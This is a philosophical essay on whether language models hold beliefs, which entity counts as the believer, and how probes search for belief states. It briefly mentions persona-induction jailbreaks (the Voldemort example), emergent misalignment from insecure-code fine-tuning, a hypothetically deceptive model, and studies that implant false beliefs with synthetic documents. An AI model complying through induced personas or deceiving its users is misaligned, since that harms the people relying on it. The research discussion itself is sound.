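According to McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and useful if it helps us to understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He admits that it is hardly useful for thermostats, which are easy to understand without it. It is more useful for a time-sharing system, a program that divides the use of a large computer among many people. If the system will not run a user's job, perhaps it believes that the user has just had a turn or has used up their quota. An engineer can often test these explanations while knowing very little about the code. Even someone with a complete listing of a program usually can't observe its current state, and simulating what it will do next might be a billion times too slow.

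McCarthy also gives criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. The set should include the obvious consequences of its members, change sensibly as information comes in, explain what the machine does to reach its goals, and be no larger than necessary. He prefers it to be as consistent as possible, but thinks we will "sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent sets of beliefs to machines and people". A machine believes p if every reasonably good set of ascriptions includes p. If one set included p and an equally good one included not-p, the machine would believe neither, though McCarthy expected such ties to be rare.

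His thermostat cannot contradict itself, because it is in only one of its three states at a time. But a hall might have two thermostats wired to one boiler, one of them faulty, so that one registers the hall as too cold and the other as too hot. We could say that two thermostats disagree, or that one heating system has contradictory beliefs about the hall. An engineer replacing the faulty part will prefer the first description, but someone wondering why the boiler keeps switching on and off may find the second more helpful.

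### How a language model produces text

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise the same problem in a harder form. A language model continues a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word:

1. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers.
2. It passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part combines it with what the model acquired in training.
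3. From the final list for the last token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next.
4. It picks one of these tokens at random, according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

The numbers that govern these calculations are the model's weights. Developers first set the weights by pre-training the model to predict an enormous amount of text, then usually adjust them by fine-tuning, for example towards answers that people rate highly. The weights stay the same during a conversation, so anything specific to that conversation is in its text and in what the model computes from it. An instance is a language model together with the text of one conversation, so a model that a million people are using at once has at least a million instances.

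Because the last step involves a random choice, two people can ask the same question and get opposite answers. If a model asked "Is the old bridge safe?" gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, the probability that two separate conversations begin with opposite answers is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42.

### Arguments for ascribing beliefs

As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?*, the interpretationist philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman think an instance has beliefs and desires because ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough. They ascribe to it the desires to be helpful, honest and harmless, plus any goals its instructions add. Suppose Ben tells a chatbot that the bridge on his way to work is closed, and ten messages later asks when he should leave home. If we ascribe to the instance a desire to help and the belief that the bridge is closed, we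 can predict that it will allow time for a detour, which nobody could do by working through billions of weights by hand.

A representationalist would also want an inner state that carries the information about the bridge from Ben's first message to the later answer. Researchers look for such states in models' internal activations. Language models at least do not work like Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table.

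Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from plain observations of what language models can do, for example that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They think it is a mistake to start from a theory of belief, or from the fact that a model only predicts the next token. They then add connections between mental capacities that we accept for people, namely that someone who answers a question knows the answer, and that whoever knows something believes it. They conclude that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense.

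Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, consider a similar argument from knowledge to belief and find it too simple. We can learn a word's meaning from a dictionary, or which animals passed in the night from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a dictionary cannot handle an unforeseen question, or withdraw an entry when a reader points out a mistake. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on how flexibly a model uses its information, and no longer on the everyday word "answer", which also applies to a railway ticket machine responding to questions about trains.

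### Objections to ascribing them

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that belief belongs to agents that can check their claims against the world. A language model will output "Burundi" when asked which country is south of Rwanda. In Shanahan's view, a model that only continues text has just calculated that "Burundi" is a likely next word. A person who doubts the answer can look at a map or go there, and will change her mind if she was wrong. Shanahan's objection is to the bare model, and he accepts that it weakens as engineers connect models to cameras, databases and robots. Many systems now search the web and run programs, then revise their answers based on the results. The objection is much weaker for these systems, although one that reads a web page is still only receiving more text.

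Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a different objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's outputs would have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, and that it cannot plausibly have them. If they are right, when an instance prints "The bridge is safe", we can't infer that it believes the bridge is safe, any more than we could if the wind had blown leaves into those words. But anyone who already ascribes beliefs and desires to the instance will probably ascribe intentions to it too, and so won't grant the second premise. The argument would also leave open whether models have beliefs that their words don't express, as dogs presumably have beliefs without words.

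Schwitzgebel has a separate reason to hesitate, which is that on his version of dispositionalism, believing something involves conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised to find the bridge closed. Something that behaved exactly like a believer but experienced nothing would be at best an in-between case. To find out whether language models believe anything, we would have to find out whether they are conscious. He expects researchers to disagree about this for a long time, because every test of consciousness depends on assumptions that some of them reject.

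In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism ascribes too much. We can make sense of machines by saying that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to clean the flat, or that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess. DeVita thinks that such explanations may fit the behaviour and still misdescribe the machine. An interpretationist will not be persuaded, because the objection assumes that a true ascription must match something inside the machine. DeVita also has the more practical worry that words like "believe" suggest that models have the states that living brains have, when psychologists and philosophers don't agree on what those states are.

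He proposes to replace "belief" with a neutral term, "B-state". A model is in a B-state when a query leads it to consult its stored information and produce an answer with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. The new term avoids misleading anyone about the model's mind, but it leaves out much of what made it useful to say that the model believes something. If we know that a model would answer "yes, closed" to a question about the bridge, we still don't know whether it will allow for the detour when Ben asks about something else.

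As a compromise, Chalmers proposes in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the models we interact with are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p, whether or not it has a mind. DeVita complains that explanations in these terms are hollow and psychological in name only. An instrumentalist would disagree, because she thinks that people's beliefs also amount to no more than being interpretable in this way.

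### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel makes a similar proposal but spells out the conditions. He calls his substitute belief*, with an asterisk, and leaves conscious experience out of it. A language model believes* p if:

- it consistently outputs p, or something to that effect, when someone asks about p directly;
- it often does so when p is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies p or claims not to know, and rarely denies anything that plainly follows from p and its other beliefs*;
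- when p and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is writing, it commonly states that conclusion or gets ready to;
- all this is fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against p.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. When asked about waffles and eggs, ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes expressed no preference until he pressed it. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. He already found the models very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

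OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several generations of far more capable models, many of which work through a problem before answering, so the cobalt confusion is no longer good evidence about what the best systems can do. The waffle example remains more relevant, because being better at chemistry does not give a model a settled preference about breakfast or stop it from changing its answer when a user insists that it is wrong. Greater knowledge helps a model mostly with the first condition. The fifth requires it to keep to an answer, which developers have to test separately.

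The conditions for belief* rule out contradictory beliefs*. To believe* that the bridge is safe, a model must rarely deny that it is safe, but to believe* that the bridge is not safe, the model must consistently deny that it is. A model that called the bridge safe half of the time would have neither belief*, much as Juliet, on Schwitzgebel's account, neither fully believes nor fully disbelieves that the races are equally intelligent. However, Schwitzgebel says that an ascription need only be good enough for the purposes at hand, and Joan might care only about how a chatbot behaves in her own conversation with it. The chatbot may meet all five conditions for believing* that the bridge is safe in her conversation, and all five for the opposite belief* in somebody else's.

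Schwitzgebel expects that people will soon forget the asterisk when they talk about what robots "believe". He imagines a robot that assists a nurse and has left some pills in a drawer. Somebody moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot returns to the drawer, finds nothing and asks whether anybody has moved them. We would naturally explain this by saying that the robot believed the pills were still there. He thinks explanations like this are how we will decide that robots "believe", and that the word's meaning will change in the process.

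### Whether inconsistency is a fault in a machine

A toaster is neither rational nor irrational, because the norms of rationality do not apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues call such things arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms apply to her and she breaks them. If language models are arational, inconsistent answers do not make them irrational.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that truth is the standard for beliefs but not for imaginings. Imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant isn't a mistake just because it is false, but believing it would be. Pre-training, however, holds a model's inner states only to the standard of predicting text. If most writers call a dangerous bridge safe, a state that leads the model to predict "safe" meets that standard. They conclude that a model with pre-training alone generally has no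 beliefs, even if its inner states represent the world. We should not require it to be coherent either, since the text it has to model is full of contradictions.

On this account, a model that has only been pre-trained has no beliefs, so it doesn't violate the norm of consistency when it calls a bridge both safe and unsafe. Fine-tuning can change this. If developers reward the model for truthful answers, truth becomes a standard for its inner states, and those states can become beliefs. Contradictory beliefs cannot both be true, so at least one of them fails that standard. The standard that makes the model a believer therefore also makes it subject to the norm of consistency.

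The account extends to credences. Hofweber and colleagues take the probability that a model answers "yes", or something to that effect, to the question "Is it the case that p?" and divide it by the total probability that it answers either yes or no, which leaves out evasive replies. Suppose a model asked whether the bridge is safe has a probability of 0.6 of saying yes, 0.2 of saying no and 0.2 of saying something else. Its credence that the bridge is safe is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. Asked whether the bridge is *not* safe, it might be equally likely to say yes and no, which gives a credence of 0.5. The two credences add up to 1.25 when they should add up to 1.

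Hofweber and colleagues use a theorem of the philosopher James Joyce to show that this is a fault in anything that aims at truth. We measure how far credences are from the truth by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the right value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one.

| Credence in "safe" and "not safe" | Distance from the truth if the bridge is safe | Distance if it is not safe |
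|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is closer to the truth whether or not the bridge is safe. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

But the definition works only for what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. If a model could lie, the probability of its saying "yes" would not be its credence. They also concede that people who rate a model's answers reward the answers they think are true, which may be false. Raters may also prefer answers that are polite or agree with them, so truth is at most one of the standards that fine-tuning sets.

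It is also hard to say when a fine-tuned model has broken the norm of consistency. Its developers trained it first to imitate inconsistent text and then to be truthful, so when it contradicts itself, it may be failing at truthfulness because it succeeded at imitation. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models on artificial text whose inconsistency researchers can control. In a related experiment, a model's probabilities varied with the amount of inconsistency in its training text. They take this largely as a sign that the norms are having an effect, though a model that merely copied its training text would presumably give the same result.

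Like models, people get much of what they believe from other people who contradict one another. Hofweber and colleagues answer that our evidence is ultimately about a world without contradictions. Most of the text that models learn from is also about that world, but a person can often go and look when two witnesses disagree.

### Weights, hardware or instance

Norms of coherence apply only to beliefs held by the same believer. If Joan thinks the bridge is safe and her husband thinks it isn't, neither need be irrational. So we can't say a machine contradicts itself until we know which of its answers belong to the same believer.

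One candidate for what holds the beliefs is the model, defined by its weights. Beckmann and Butlin list Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting it. First, a model is an abstract mathematical object and need not be running anywhere. Second, it does not change during a conversation, but whatever Ben is talking to does change, because it learns that the bridge is closed. Third, the model behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits all of them.

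The believer could also be the hardware. But a company may process one of Ben's messages in New York, the next in Texas and the one after that in California. Ben would then be talking to three believers in turn, each of which might be talking to strangers at the same time.

The instance avoids both problems, because it belongs to one conversation wherever the computing happens. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the instance to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may track the cart's contents, but a customer can still add a book today and find it there tomorrow.

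The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that too little holds an instance together. A person's memories and intentions persist from one moment to the next, but in his view only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of a conversation to another. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries over much more than the transcript. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before Claude began writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Something like an intention lasted for several tokens before the word "rabbit" appeared in the transcript.

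Their reply shows that Birch underestimates the links, but they still depend on the transcript. When a conversation moves to another server, the stored results are usually discarded and the new server recomputes them from the text. If the weights are the same, this restores almost exactly the same states, including the plan to end on "rabbit".

If the company switches to a different model mid-conversation, the new weights produce new states from the same text. A model that took over after "His hunger" might end the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin think one mind has then replaced another. Chalmers would rather say that we are still talking to the same thing, which he calls a thread, a series of instances that take over the conversation from one another. If the answer about the bridge changed from "safe" to "not safe" when the models switched, this would be a disagreement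 between two minds on the first view and a single believer changing its answer on the second.

### Characters and personas

None of these candidates accounts for the fact that language models play characters. Shanahan and two colleagues described chatbots this way in 2023, and supported the description with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers questions about it and then reveals it. If the player goes back a step and asks for the object again, the chatbot may name a different one that also fits its answers. The chatbot was playing someone who had a particular object in mind, but it never had one in mind itself.

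An actor playing a frightened traveller may say that the bridge is about to collapse without believing it, but she has her own opinions about bridges and will express them after the play. Shanahan's comparison suggests that when a model stops playing one character, it may only start playing another.

Beckmann and Butlin agree that models play characters but think some of these are more than passing roles. They reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile of values and traits that recurs across unrelated conversations. The helpful assistant is one, because developers train models to return to it. Another is the "evil" persona that appeared when researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. A model can also play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. The difference affects behaviour. When the assistant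 plays the villain Voldemort, it still refuses harmful requests, but if a user induces the character deeply enough, the model complies.

Beckmann and Butlin describe two ways of counting personas. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that are at work whenever a given persona is active, so every conversation with the assistant is with the same mind. They do not choose between these views and a third, that the mind is the instance.

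One objection is that a persona is more like a personality than a person. The railway worker Phineas Gage became rude and impulsive after an iron rod went through his head, but hardly anybody thinks that a new person took his place. Gage also kept his memories, and when an instance changes persona, the new persona likewise has access to everything from earlier in the conversation. This makes it harder to claim that a new mind has come into existence. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Gage had one body throughout, while in a language model coherent values and traits may be the best guide to where one mind ends and another begins.

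### Two conversations about the bridge

Joan asks a chatbot whether the old bridge is safe, and it says that it is. Her husband puts the same question to the same model in a separate conversation, and it says that the bridge is not safe. Both conversations are with the helpful assistant, and neither has changed model. If we assume that each answer expresses a belief whenever there is anything there to have one, the choice of believer determines what has happened:

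| The believer | What the two answers amount to |
|---|---|
| the model, defined by its weights | one believer contradicting itself |
| the instance | two believers disagreeing |
| the persona within one conversation | two believers disagreeing |
| the persona across all conversations | one believer contradicting itself |
| none, because the model only plays roles | two characters disagreeing, played by something that believes neither claim |

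If we treated the hardware as the believer, whether it held contradictory beliefs would depend on whether both messages happened to reach the same machine, which is a good reason not to treat it that way.

The first verdict is open to doubt. If the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.7 in both conversations, its credence was the same both times, and chance produced the opposite answers. It would be like a woman who is 70 per cent sure that the bridge is safe and draws lots to decide which answer to give. She is unsure but has no contradictory beliefs. The conversations begin to differ only after the first word, when each instance's input includes its own answer. One instance is then likely to plan Joan's route over the bridge, and the other to plan her husband's around it.

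The answers might instead differ because the conversations do. Joan may have mentioned that the bridge passed an inspection, while her husband mentioned that he saw a crack. The model then resembles Lewis with his two maps of Princeton, and we could represent it by a function from conversations to belief states. But both of Lewis's maps included most of what he learned, whereas Joan's conversation and her husband's normally share only the model's weights. If he pastes her transcript into his conversation, his instance may change its answer, but hers will still recommend the bridge. The two instances are therefore more like two passengers with different maps than like Lewis. If a service saves notes from one conversation and uses them in another, the instances become more like one believer, at least about whatever is in the notes.

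An engineer fixing the model may still have good reason to ascribe both beliefs to it, because retraining the weights can correct both answers at once. Joan wants to know what the chatbot will say next, so she should ascribe a belief only to the instance she is talking to. On McCarthy's view, both ascriptions could be legitimate, like the two descriptions of the thermostats in the hall. Shanahan has suggested that the word "I" in a chatbot's reply may likewise refer to different things in different contexts.

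A realist about machine belief will want a better reason than convenience for counting one believer or two, and so should an interpretationist. Goldstein and Lederman look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing simple and coherent beliefs to them. If we divide a system wherever its answers conflict, each part will be coherent, and we will never find a machine that contradicts itself. This is the same mistake as adding a new fragment to explain every slip Lewis makes, and Goldstein and Lederman guard against it by requiring that we not divide the system too finely.

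Suppose Joan's chatbot calls a bridge safe in one message and unsafe in the next, although she has told it nothing new and it is otherwise as helpful and polite as before. The model is the same and shows no sign of a new persona, so we have no independent reason to count a second believer. If the chatbot has beliefs at all, either it has changed its mind for no reason or it has contradictory beliefs. We could begin to find out which by seeing whether it plans a route over the bridge while still warning her not to use it.

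## Searching for beliefs inside language models

Watching which route a chatbot plans is one way to find out whether it believes that Joan's bridge is safe. A representationalist would also look inside the model for a state that carries the information that the bridge is safe. For that state to count as a belief, the model would have to use it when writing in many kinds of conversation, as Fodor thought people use the sentences in their belief boxes. A model with contradictory beliefs would have a second such state, which carries the information that the bridge is not safe.

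Searching for beliefs is easier in a language model than in a brain, because anyone with a copy of the model can read every number in it, change some of them, and run it again from the same starting point.

### Reading activations with probes

A model's weights are fixed, but it computes new activations for each text. These are lists of thousands of numbers, one list for each token at each layer. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) suggest that a model's standing representations are in its weights and its activations are what it has in mind at the moment. Similarly, Tom's diary brings only one of his two beliefs about Tuesday to mind.

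A probe is a small classifier that reads a piece of information from activations. To build one that reads truth, researchers usually take these steps:

1. They collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".
2. They run the model on each statement and record its activations at one layer.
3. They train the probe to label each set of activations "true" or "false", without giving it the statements themselves.
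4. They test it on new statements.

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by its own fixed number, adds the results and labels the statement true if the total is above a cut-off. Suppose there were only two activations, a and b, and the probe computed 2a − b with a cut-off of 0. It would label a statement with activations 3 and 1 true, because the total is 5, and one with activations 1 and 4 false, because the total is −2. In effect, training the probe means finding a direction along which true statements lie further than false ones.

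If the probe labels new statements correctly, the activations carry information that correlates with truth. But the model may not use that information, just as a doctor can tell a man's age from an X-ray of his bones even though the man himself never uses his bones to work out his age.

### The network that learned Othello

Kenneth Li and colleagues found a way to check whether a model uses the information a probe finds in it. In 2023 they trained a language model on the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over each other's discs. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no rules and no picture of the board. The model learned to produce legal moves in games that were not in its training data. Goldstein and Levinstein use this model as their main example in discussing five conditions philosophers have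 placed on representation.

One condition is that a state carries information about what it represents. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

The state must also affect behaviour. The probes' success does not show this, because the activations might only record the list of moves, and the probes might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that a probe would classify, say, a white square as black. The model then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. The model was therefore using the state that the probes had found.

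Fodor also required that representations interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. The evidence that language models meet this requirement is mixed. When the researchers trained the Othello model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, it did just as well in those games. But others have since found that it chooses moves partly by applying many narrow rules. Goldstein and Levinstein also concede that the rules of Othello are a kind of grammar, so a model could learn them without understanding anything about physical objects.

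On structural theories, the relations among representations must mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein draw on studies of other models for this condition. Researchers who probed Llama 2, a language model from Meta, could recover the approximate locations of cities and dates of events. GPT-3, which was trained only on text, could work out the names of blue shades from a few examples of red shades and their numerical colour codes.

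The last condition is that some process must have selected the state for what it does. Natural selection favoured toads whose brains respond to small, dark, moving objects, because those toads caught more flies. Goldstein and Levinstein say that training selects a model's weights in much the same way. Hofweber and colleagues doubted that pre-training alone produces beliefs, because it rewards only the prediction of text. But natural selection rewards toads only for surviving and reproducing, and their brains still have the function of detecting flies. Similarly, if representing the board helps a model to predict moves, that can be the function of the model's states.

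Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but inconclusive evidence that they are disposed to pursue goals, which most theories of belief also require. Some models now plan and write software over many steps, but their goals come from users, they often start a session with no memory of earlier ones, and slightly rewording a request can change what they do. The Othello model shows how a model can have representations without clear evidence of a goal, since it represents the board but was trained only to predict the next move, not to win.

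It also shows how a probe's design can rule out finding a contradiction. Each probe had to label a square black, white or empty, so none could have shown that the model represented a square as both black and white.

### A probe that assumes consistency

To train a truth probe with labels, researchers must already know which statements are true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or not even, although nobody knows which.

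The researchers run the model on both members of each pair, and the probe gives each member a score s between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity, its loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = (s(p) − (1 − s(not-p)))² + (min(s(p), s(not-p)))²

The first part is small if the two scores add up to about 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the second part adds a penalty unless one of the scores is close to 0.

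| Score for p | Score for not-p | First part | Second part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Swapping the two scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the method sorts statements into two groups without showing which group is true. If a model stored both p and not-p as true, we would expect high scores for both, and that pattern has the highest loss in the table. Training therefore steers the probe away from any state that behaves like this. If the trained probe still gave both statements high scores, the researchers would treat this as an error in the probe. The method looks for a state in which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, so it cannot discover contradictory beliefs. Davidson's interpreter had a similar problem,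 because she worked out what "nicht" meant by assuming that the speaker would not accept both a sentence and its negation.

Consistency is also too weak a test, because states other than belief pass it. A probe that gave a score of 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it would have a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to remove this shortcut, but others remain. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that a probe could track whether most Westerners believe a statement, or whether it is true and easy to verify. In earlier experiments, they had found that the method is fragile when sentences are rephrased with negations.

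Levinstein and Herrmann found the same weakness in probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained with labels. The training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. Giving the probes some training on other negated sentences did not help.

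Later work suggests why. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, a study by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that language models track truth along two directions. One separates true statements from false ones in general, while the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation. In a simplified form:

| Statement | General direction | Direction that reverses with "not" |
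|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | true end | true end |
| Lyon is the capital of France | false end | false end |
| Paris is not the capital of France | false end | true end |
| Lyon is not the capital of France | true end | false end |

Training a probe only on sentences without "not" does not separate the two directions. If the probe relies on the second direction, it will label both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" true. Anyone who trusted this probe would conclude that the model had contradictory beliefs about Paris, even though the general direction correctly classifies both true and false sentences, with or without "not".

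### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a state found by a probe is like a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about subjects on which the model ought to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. Researchers can test this with settled facts about geography, but not with claims such as "humans have free will".

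Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with one another. If the state marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should handle negations and conjunctions as well as simple sentences.

A uniform state works the same way across subjects, so a probe trained on cities can also read what the model believes about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth one way for cities and another way for plants would still have beliefs in some sense. A model with fragmented beliefs could still meet this requirement if all its fragments encoded beliefs the same way. If they encoded beliefs differently, a probe trained on one fragment would miss the others.

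Finally, the model must use the state. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain, and it recommends the umbrella. If researchers shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model might recommend the newspaper instead. This test is harder to apply to beliefs than to an Othello board, because what a believer does also depends on its goals. A model that wanted to deceive us would also use true beliefs, but very differently from an honest one.

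The coherence standard allows contradictory beliefs, because Herrmann and Levinstein do not require models to be more coherent than people. But under this standard, we can identify a pair of contradictory beliefs only in a model that is coherent about most other things.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four standards to several language models in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the activations passed between layers and on the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism. In large models, the probes distinguished true statements from false ones well, and shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

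They take these results to support the view that language models can have beliefs, at least on theories that define belief by its role. The result for use is especially important because a probe's success alone does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. But coherence was moderate, which may be because the models represent some claims inconsistently or because the probes read a consistent state imperfectly.

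### Whether a new belief replaces an old one

One way to look for contradictory beliefs is to give a model a new belief that conflicts with an old one and see whether it still holds the old one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, they had another model write roughly 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as common knowledge. They then fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

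The fine-tuned models generally relied on the new claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them when another model argued against them. Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on ordinary general knowledge and applied it to the new claims and the facts they contradicted. The probe mostly labelled the new claims true and the original facts false, except for the most absurd claims. This suggests that the new belief replaced the old one, as when Joan changes her mind after reading an inspection report.

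Information can survive fine-tuning without still being a belief. The fine-tuning they used adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so removing the new weights would bring back the old answer. But while the new weights are in place, the original weights alone do not determine what the model does. A representationalist who counted all the information recoverable from the original weights as belief would be ignoring Fodor's requirement that the model be able to use that information.

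A more demanding probe did find a difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, and also included 20 topics with no implanted claims. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were the most plausible ones, which were all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

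Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly disbelieved the rest. The artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a claim appeared. A person may likewise remember that a fact seemed odd when she learned it and still believe it.

The best candidate for contradictory beliefs is a model that researchers trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Under this law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth, when it actually falls to a quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it what was wrong with a passage that stated the law, it correctly picked out the law.

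This resembles David Lewis pointing one way on the train and another on Nassau Street. We could say that the model uses a fragment containing the cube law to solve problems and one containing the square law to find mistakes. But a single, consistent set of credences would also explain the result. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.7 in the cube law and 0.95 in each of the other claims in the passage. It should use the cube law for calculations, because that law is probably right. It should also name the cube law if someone tells it the passage contains a mistake, because that is the claim most likely to be false.

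Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs that a model inwardly rejects a claim it acts on. To train a model to accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt, they fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim stated in that part. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on a new false claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. They then measured how strongly activations in the model's middle layers pushed it towards producing words such as "false" and "incorrect".

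When the original model read a false claim in the marked place, these words came up much more strongly than when it read no claim. In the fine-tuned model, they came up no more for false claims than for true ones. This is some evidence that the model was not just playing along, but weaker evidence that the old belief had gone, because someone with contradictory beliefs need not think either is false. When Tom looks at his diary, he does not think "this is wrong", because his colleague's remark does not come to mind.

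Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for relying on the claims without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores further on some tests, but they warn that it also made the scores harder to trust, because they had trained the model on nearly the same measure they used to detect belief.

### Why probes need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that probes alone cannot distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it, as someone might accept that a man's tooth is gold just to keep a conversation going. What a person merely accepts can affect her reasoning, fit with her other assumptions and be true, so it could do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. We can discover that she does not believe it if we change the stakes, such as by offering her a bet, or give her new evidence. Testing a language model in the same way requires observing what it does in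 varied circumstances.

One of Slocum and colleagues' own results supports this argument. Besides fine-tuning models, they gave a model a persuasive prompt that asserted the false claim. The ordinary probe again mostly labelled the claim true and the original fact false. But the prompted model often abandoned the claim when another model challenged it. If they had relied on that probe alone, they would have ascribed the same belief to the prompted and fine-tuned models.

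Friedman and Duede similarly argue that if a model's beliefs are fragmented, so that it has different beliefs in different circumstances, a probe applied in only one circumstance will miss this. They compare studying isolated components to examining an ostrich feather, from which nobody would guess that birds fly. They would rather start with what models do in many kinds of conversation, and they think researchers can often set aside the question of whether models have beliefs.

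They are right that researchers need behaviour to know where to look. But a probe can also be part of such a study, because behaviour alone may not reveal whether the gravity model has two opinions about gravity or one uncertain opinion. A researcher could apply the same probe while the model solves a problem, corrects an essay and explains the tides, and see whether the reading changes when the behaviour does.

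### What would count as two contradictory beliefs

A language model has to keep track of what people believe as well as what is true. In a story, a character named Ben may think a bridge is open after the narrator has said it is closed. A model reading the story could represent both that the bridge is closed and that Ben believes it is open. These two representations are consistent.

Researchers have found evidence that language models represent what other agents believe. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes on a model's attention heads that read out how likely a claim is from a particular agent's point of view. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many attention heads in a video-processing model carry information about what the protagonist believes. If we mistook a representation of another agent's conflicting belief for the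 model's own belief, we would wrongly conclude that the model held contradictory beliefs.

The word "belief" can also mislead. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that probes can read "belief states" from ordinary language models. These are the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible hidden states of the process generating the text. For a process with two states, the belief state might be 0.8 for one and 0.2 for the other. The probabilities always add up to 1, so belief states in this sense are coherent by definition.

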